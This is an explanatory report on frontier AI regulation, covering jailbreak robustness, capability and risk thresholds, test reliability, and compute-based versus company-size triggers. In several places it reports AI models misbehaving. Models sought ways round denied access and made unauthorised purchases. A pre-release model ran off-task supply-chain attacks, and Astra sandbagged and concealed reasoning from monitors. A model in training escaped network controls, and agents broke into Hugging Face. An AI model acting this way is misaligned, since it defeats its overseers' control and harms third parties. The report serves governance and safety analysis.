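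The method assumes that the public will send the same mix of queries as the testers did and that attackers won't adapt. But attackers do adapt after a patch, because the old attack has stopped working. The researchers also never checked a forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a million-fold increase. They expect the line to hold that far, but nobody has shown that it does. For now, the method is more useful for deciding whether a model needs more work than for declaring it safe.

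### Are the repairs adding up?

Safeguards have become stronger, at least where companies have invested in them, so not every patch merely sends attackers to an equally easy route. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, the expert needed ten minutes and used a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

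This progress came from many repairs together. Companies added layers of training and monitoring, and worked harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. The Institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so developers can't expect a more capable model to resist attacks better without that work.

Later figures are more mixed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the Institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't verify the final version. The earlier figure of seven hours was for biology, which companies defend most heavily, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped. According to the security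 company Penligent's account of the system card, the testers went on to find universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones they reported, and the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI's Astra did better than Sol in the company's own tests, which used attacks the company chose. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The share that got past the model's refusals therefore fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, nearly a fivefold reduction.

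An outside comparison shows how much the developer matters. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. An attacker who doesn't mind which model answers will choose one that is cheap to break.

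Expert hours are also an imperfect measure. Government testers can have help that a criminal lacks. In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. But attackers can automate some of the work, and seven hours of a specialist's time is a much weaker barrier if a program can do the same job. In February 2026 the Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

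Even strong safeguards protect only the systems that have them. As training becomes cheaper, more developers can build a model with a given dangerous ability, and some will publish the weights. The Institute's 2025 report estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. It argues that good safeguards on the leading models can still delay when misuse becomes cheap and widespread, and it calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use that time to repair vulnerable software and prepare for attacks.

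## How does a rule based on dangerous capabilities work?

A patch usually leaves a model's ability in place, so some rules require protections once that ability reaches a dangerous level, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Leading developers already do this under their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the whole procedure, and a government could require much the same steps by law.

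### From a harmful scenario to a release decision

The developer begins by describing a harmful scenario. OpenAI, for example, considers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. AI must have a plausible way of causing the harm, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools available in 2021, OpenAI's baseline, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. It tracks three areas that meet these conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

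The developer then names the ability that the scenario requires. Suppose someone with a little scientific training wants to make a known biological weapon. General knowledge of biology is easy to find, but that person may not know what to do when a laboratory step fails. The worrying ability is therefore being able to help a novice past such obstacles. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, and include laboratory troubleshooting.

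The next step is to set thresholds, and OpenAI sets two in each area. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help |
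| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

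Testers then check whether the model has reached a threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could get from it, OpenAI uses the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and, where necessary, a special version that almost never refuses. The company runs automated tests first. If the results are unclear, it can bring in experts or commission laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and uses its own judgement to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

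A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The developer lists the ways the harm could happen, chooses safeguards against each one and measures how well they work. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter terms. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

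OpenAI runs this procedure on new frontier models. It repeats the procedure on an existing model if it plans to publish the weights or let customers train the model further, or if a small update has made the model unexpectedly more capable.

Each step leaves room for argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and points out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. It also finds it unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards against misuse. A government that copied the procedure would have to decide how much to require, and it would probably want someone other than the company selling the model to make the final decision.

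### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, without waiting for firmer proof.

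The evidence became stronger during August. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

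OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against the model attacking something on its own. It encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated the systems that ran the model and set classifiers to check every token (a word or piece of a word) it produced. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the model.

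Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards can also mistakenly slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it first. On 18 August the company was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

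By then OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, though smaller-scale work continued. The company could reasonably argue that its new controls were the missing standard and that it had stopped the work that failed to meet them. But it was writing the standard while deciding whether Astra met it, so outsiders can't easily check the decision. The slowdown was also partly a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't be attributed entirely to the threshold.

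After the model's release, another model, still in training, got round OpenAI's network controls on 20 September and reached the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company also asks for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, during training.

A voluntary threshold can also weaken under competition. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Such a clause is understandable for a company acting alone, but a law that applied to every developer would remove much of the reason for it.

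### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Both judgements can be right, because a model may save a skilled team a great deal of work without enabling it to create a novel weapon.

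With Astra, OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, whereas Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 despite the help it could give. Two laws with the same threshold could differ in the same way, depending on whether duties begin when a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability or only once someone has established it. A developer that was unsure about its model would have to add protections under the first law but could proceed without them under the second.

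### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already use such limits. For instance, US aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

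Risk depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on how many people want to cause harm, their access to the model, and society's defences. If a developer ignores the other factors and asks only whether a catastrophe is possible, it may set its threshold too low and restrict a model that poses little danger. Training compute is an even rougher guide to risk than capabilities, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

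They suggest using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a government will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. Each year, 20 groups attempt such an attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success by *u*. When *u* is small, the added yearly risk is about 20*u*, so the government can accept *u* up to 1 in 200,000. If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from getting the model's help, the added risk falls to about 2*u*, and the acceptable value rises to 1 in 20,000. The government would then set its capability threshold where tests suggest that a model gives that much help.

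The calculation makes the government's assumptions visible. It also lets officials apply the same standard to biological weapons and cyberattacks, which they couldn't do by comparing test scores from two unrelated subjects. Because the government sets its limit before the tests, a company has less room to decide afterward that the risk it found is acceptable.

The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If 200 groups attempt an attack instead of 20, both acceptable values fall tenfold. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears that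 risk.

### How reliable are the tests?

Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds only if testers can measure capability. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. If a law had set its threshold anywhere between the lowest and the highest, whether the extra duties applied to Sol would have depended on the calculation used.

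Even an accurate score may reveal little about what people can do with a model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that testers of a general-purpose model, unlike testers of a single-purpose system, don't know what job it should do or which inputs it will receive. They usually measure broad abilities with artificial questions that don't resemble real work. This is one reason Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and their effects. Their criticism applies less to a test of a particular scenario, such as breaking out of a browser, because the tester knows what would count as success.

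Biology is harder, because the model can give advice but a person still has to do the laboratory work. A randomised trial in 2025 gave laboratory tasks to 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models. On the main outcome, 5.2 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, so good answers from a model evidently don't always lead to success in the laboratory.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit to novices, though, because so few people succeeded. If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent roughly four people in one group and five in the other. The models also dated from mid-2025, well before Astra and Mythos 5, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the result to declare current models safe.

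Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is if testers don't find the best way to draw out an ability, a problem known as under-elicitation. The gap can be large. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that GPT-4 could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps. Developers later trained models specifically to do this, and their abilities rose drastically, but testers could not have used that technique when GPT-4 was released because it didn't exist yet.

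OpenAI therefore treats every test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. A regulator could do the same by setting the threshold somewhat below the level it considers dangerous and requiring new tests when techniques improve. Such a margin would cover some harmless models, and it would come too late for models whose weights are already public.

### Why behaviour needs its own test

The tests above measure capability, but the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of supply-chain attacks measured what Astra would do without being asked. A pre-release version completed such attacks on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in September. The Institute ran the test with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, so the figures don't estimate how often this would happen in normal use.

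A capability test could have shown that Astra can attack a supplier's software, but not that it would do so during another job. However, the difference between the two models may partly reflect skill, because a run counts only if the model completes the attack, and Sol may sometimes have tried and failed. To separate a model's tendency to attack from its skill, testers would also need to count attempts.

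OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. In one test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the models met obstacles such as a denied request for access. Sol looked for a way round the restriction in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. In simulated office work with no policy on when to ask for approval, Sol caused harmful side effects such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8 percent of cases and Astra in 3.4 percent. The results vary so much with the situation that no single number can describe a model's propensity to misbehave, and a regulator would have to test the situations that matter most.

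Propensity can also affect a release decision. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A law based only on capability could not have required that decision if the safeguards for the model's capability level were already in place.

### Models that recognise a test

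A model that recognises a test could mislead testers by failing on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or by behaving better than it would elsewhere. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being caught, the model succeeded. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. This matters because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble.

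OpenAI told Astra to evade detection in these tests, so the results show that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so without being told to. OpenAI still lists awareness of being tested as a limitation on its alignment results.

The 2025 framework offers two remedies for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Testers can look for a method that overcomes it, or they can assume a cautiously high value for the ability being tested. A regulator could require that assumption whenever a developer can't show that its model performed as well as it could. Good behaviour is harder to verify, because a more realistic test helps only until the model learns to recognise it as a test.

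### Abilities that nobody listed

A capability rule covers only the dangers that someone thought of, and developers don't always know what their next model will be able to do. Pachocki proposes using perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on a list of dangers. It shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen before, with lower values meaning better predictions. On OpenAI's main dataset, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. New abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared as it fell, but Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which ones would emerge at which level.

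He suggests that developers agree on a level of perplexity that none of them will pass until they can better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea of shared limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Each time a model was about to exceed a limit, its developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

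Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal threshold, which Mint's *Explained* lists and several of which Pachocki acknowledges. Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. The number doesn't correspond to any particular task, and it misses improvements made after the initial training, including chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, and near that limit a small change in perplexity may bring a large gain in ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures and that OpenAI has not settled how the limits would be enforced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among others. That seems the most sensible use. A sudden improvement could prompt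 a wider search for new abilities, while the choice of safeguards would still depend on tests of those abilities.

### Acting before the first catastrophe

Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, but the main argument against waiting for real incidents is that the worst dangers, such as attacks with AI-designed diseases, have no incident record to learn from. A capability threshold lets the regulator act on laboratory evidence instead. The computer scientist Ion Stoica objects to judging systems by their abilities at all, a view that favours rules on deployment.

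Such evidence can be quite concrete, as it was for Astra. In a test, OpenAI saw the model break out of a browser and use two previously unknown flaws, and the company began reporting those flaws to the people who could repair them. A regulator with the same results could have required stronger safeguards before the public got access. A rough threshold can therefore be useful for cybersecurity even when nobody can estimate the exact risk.

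False alarms do harm, however. OpenAI delayed its research, and people who defend computer systems had to wait for Astra's most advanced functions. If no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented one or none was coming. A regulator would therefore need to review its thresholds regularly, or precautions would accumulate without anyone learning which were necessary.

Thresholds also do not protect against harm that occurs below them. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and its main training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. A rule that requires developers to test dangerous abilities must therefore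 also require them to contain the tests.

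## Should computing power or company size decide who is covered?

A law that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities must first specify which developers have to test. Legislators base this on criteria they can measure before testing, such as training compute, training cost, revenue or research spending, because the test results don't exist yet.

### What a trigger has to do

A company should be able to find out whether a law will apply to it before it spends money on a model, and the answer should be easy to check and hard to dispute. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has similar aims. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it.

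Capability does badly by these standards. A model's abilities emerge during training, and experts may still disagree about them afterwards, as METR's three incompatible figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one.

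Training compute is easier to know in advance. For most language models it is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in the training data, and developers plan both numbers before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily, but it admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities.

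### The numbers in laws and proposals

The EU uses a higher compute threshold to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk." Under the AI Act, these are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches that threshold or the provider expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models using criteria besides compute.

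The EU's legal test moves as the best models improve, but its compute figure stays at 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass that figure within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

California first tried to combine compute with cost in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have covered a model if its training both used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It would also have covered a new model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered one, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Supporters argued in *What does SB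 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the cost test would leave the vast majority of AI start-ups with little or no new work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

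California enacted SB 53 exactly a year later. It kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but replaced the test of model cost with one of company size. The fullest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue the previous year. Developers above the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in June. Its rules would cover a company that develops models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill based on the proposal with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

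Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute test. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

### One large model and one small one

To see how much the choice between computing power and company size matters, suppose a large company trains a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs $120 million at $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The company earns $5 billion a year from AI and spends $3 billion on AI research.

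The company also trains a small model with 30 billion weights. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and costs $2.7 million. The large model solves 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The small one solves 50 percent when it answers immediately, but 76 percent when it can reason at length first.

Now suppose that a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget trains the same small model instead.

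| Trigger | Large model, large company | Small model, large company | Small model, start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption: over 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047: over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53: over 10^26 FLOP, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered, with full duties | Company covered because of its large model, but most duties don't extend to the small one | Not covered |
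| Anthropic: over 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research | Covered | Company covered, and its risk reports include every model it offers to customers | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion in research | Covered | Company covered | Not covered |

The small model takes about one forty-fourth of the compute and is nearly as good at hacking when it has time to reason. Compute thresholds miss it no matter who makes it, and rules based on company size can cover it only if a large company makes it. The European Commission could still designate the start-up's model, but the Commission would first have to know about it.

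SB 1047's cost test would also have made coverage depend on the price of computing. If that price halved, training the large model would cost $60 million, and the bill would no longer cover it, even though the model was the same. This would have addressed a common criticism of the original compute test, that it would cover more and more companies as computing became cheaper. But a dangerous model doesn't become safer because it costs less to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

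### Ability that training compute misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The same model does better on many tasks when it has longer to reason, but the computing power used for that reasoning doesn't count as training compute.

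OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects a few months later. The two writers also expect reinforcement learning to account for more of the progress at the frontier, while using much less compute than the earlier training stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

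The o1-mini example is a stronger argument against California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP than against the EU's of 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion weights, though they caution that this may be wrong. By the formula above, a model that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold but only about 17 trillion to reach the EU's, so the EU's might have covered it.

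Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. As frontier models grow, any fixed threshold will eventually include models well behind the frontier, and regulators with few technical staff will have to divide their attention among more companies.

### How should a developer count compute?

The formula gives a quick estimate, but a law needs exact rules about which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run that failed. If a future model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its everyday use might count as training. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, legislators would have to decide whether a model built on that design is covered even when its training falls below the threshold.

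Legislators and regulators have settled some questions about what counts toward a model's training compute. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate artificial data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer can also make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the EU adds the larger model's compute when deciding whether the small one is general-purpose. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by shrinking a model.

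Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the remaining questions can be answered, but they expect states to answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another. Companies would also have an incentive to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training runs to catch them. Outsiders can't easily verify compute either. Ball and Ramakrishnan could not establish whether OpenAI's o1 or o3 had passed 10^26 FLOP, because OpenAI had not published the figure.

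### Gains from outside the model

A company or a user can make a finished model more capable without retraining it. Researchers from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call such improvements "non-model gains" and identify three main sources (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

The first is more computing power at the time of use. With one such technique, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion weights performed about as well as o3-mini. A model that small would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^25 FLOP. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

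Better software around the model and fine-tuning for a narrow task also help. Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger to make Big Sleep, which the researchers describe as the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own software around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once someone publishes how to build such a system, others can copy it at little cost.

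Finally, an organisation can give a model something its developer never had, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousand times more training compute would have. On those tasks, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26. The developer can't easily test for such gains in advance, but only the few organisations that have such resources can obtain them.

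Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known improvements from outside software, including Big Sleep, started with models at or near the frontier, and they do not conclude that regulators should ignore the model. A weak model limits what outside software can achieve. But they worry that more people will be able to do dangerous things as the models available to everyone improve, even if the best results still come from the frontier.

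Their findings also show a gap in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which counts only spending meant to develop or train models. A company that spent heavily on software around another developer's model might never reach $1 billion by that definition. Goemans and colleagues would therefore make a provider responsible for at least some of the risk when its system is much more capable than the underlying model. They admit that regulators would struggle to distinguish those providers from the many whose products add little to the model.

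### Why regulate the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. US regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after it ships. They regulate banks largely as institutions because one procedural failure can quickly make a safe financial product risky. An AI system used by millions of people can similarly become dangerous when someone finds a new jailbreak.

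Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, or run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold. Duties that began only when a model went on sale would also have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in.

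Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so requiring a full report after every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in their models, with extra reports before major decisions.

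They expect a spending test to need fewer updates than a compute test, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A spending test is also easier for legislators who aren't AI experts to understand. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one. SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue together.

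The choice of financial measure still matters. A new developer could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything. SB 53's revenue test would give it only the lighter duties, while a test based on research spending would cover it fully. Anthropic's test for AI revenue is hard to apply when a company adds AI to an existing product such as a search engine, because someone must decide how much of the product's revenue comes from AI.

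### What a company-size test misses

Small companies are the most obvious gap. The start-up in the example could train its model about 370 times before spending $1 billion on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. In their view, strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They want governments to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

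Openly released weights cause a related problem, because a rule can require a large developer to test a model before publishing it, but the people who download it may operate at far too small a scale to be covered. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the large model in the example, that would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but someone could remove the model's trained refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute.

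Someone can also get a model without a research budget by stealing it. Anthropic's proposal would require covered developers to protect their weights and watch for rivals copying their models through distillation. These duties can make theft less likely, but a test based on the original developer's size doesn't give a regulator authority over whoever ends up with the stolen copy.

Goemans and colleagues add that requiring companies to hold licenses can protect established firms from competition, and that internal safety procedures can turn into box-ticking. A high spending threshold reduces the first danger by exempting small competitors, but this means their models are not covered.

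### Compute as a first filter

The case for a compute trigger is stronger if it only selects models for closer examination, as Koessler and colleagues propose. Testers can then clear a harmless model that exceeds the threshold. SB 1047 would have partly worked this way. Developers would have had to assess, before releasing a covered model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An earlier version of the bill would have let developers make a "positive safety determination" if they could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, according to a California State Senate analysis.

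This partly answers Newsom's complaint about large but harmless systems. However, SB 1047 would also have required every covered developer to have cybersecurity protections, a means of shutting the model down and a written safety protocol before training began, whatever later tests showed.

If crossing the threshold leads only to a test, the government can set it fairly low. Suppose that 50 new models a year exceed 10^25 FLOP, 10 of them exceed 10^26, and each costs $1 million to test. Setting the threshold at 10^25 instead of 10^26 then adds $40 million a year in testing. That money would be well spent if one of the extra 40 models could help someone make a biological weapon, but wasted otherwise. Catching the small model in the example, though, would require a threshold below 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cover many more models and many small developers.

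A filter therefore needs another way to cover dangerous models that fall below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models. Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need a capability threshold because dangerous models could take less compute to train. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan would cautiously consider covering any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities.

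This second route again gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A start-up may decide not to run a test if reporting an alarming result would make it subject to the law, so government or independent testers would have to examine some smaller models.

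## Can rules on deployment do the work instead?

Rules on deployment apply to how people offer and use a model, so they can cover a small developer's model that falls below every threshold for computing power or company size. But "deployment rule" can mean either of two kinds of rule that work quite differently.

Use-based rules classify applications, as the AI Act does by level of risk. Before selling a system for a high-risk purpose, a developer must document that the system meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and data governance (Stoica, 2026, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*). A deployment control instead specifies who may use a particular model, with which tools and permissions, under what monitoring and on what scale.

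A use-based rule would require the same documents for hiring software whether it ran on a weak model or a strong one, while a deployment control on a model that can break into computers would apply to recruiters and banks alike.

### One model with several sets of safeguards

Anthropic released one underlying model under two names in June 2026. Classifiers check for risky requests to the public version, Claude Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to distil the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, so an attacker who fools it gains less than one who fools Fable.

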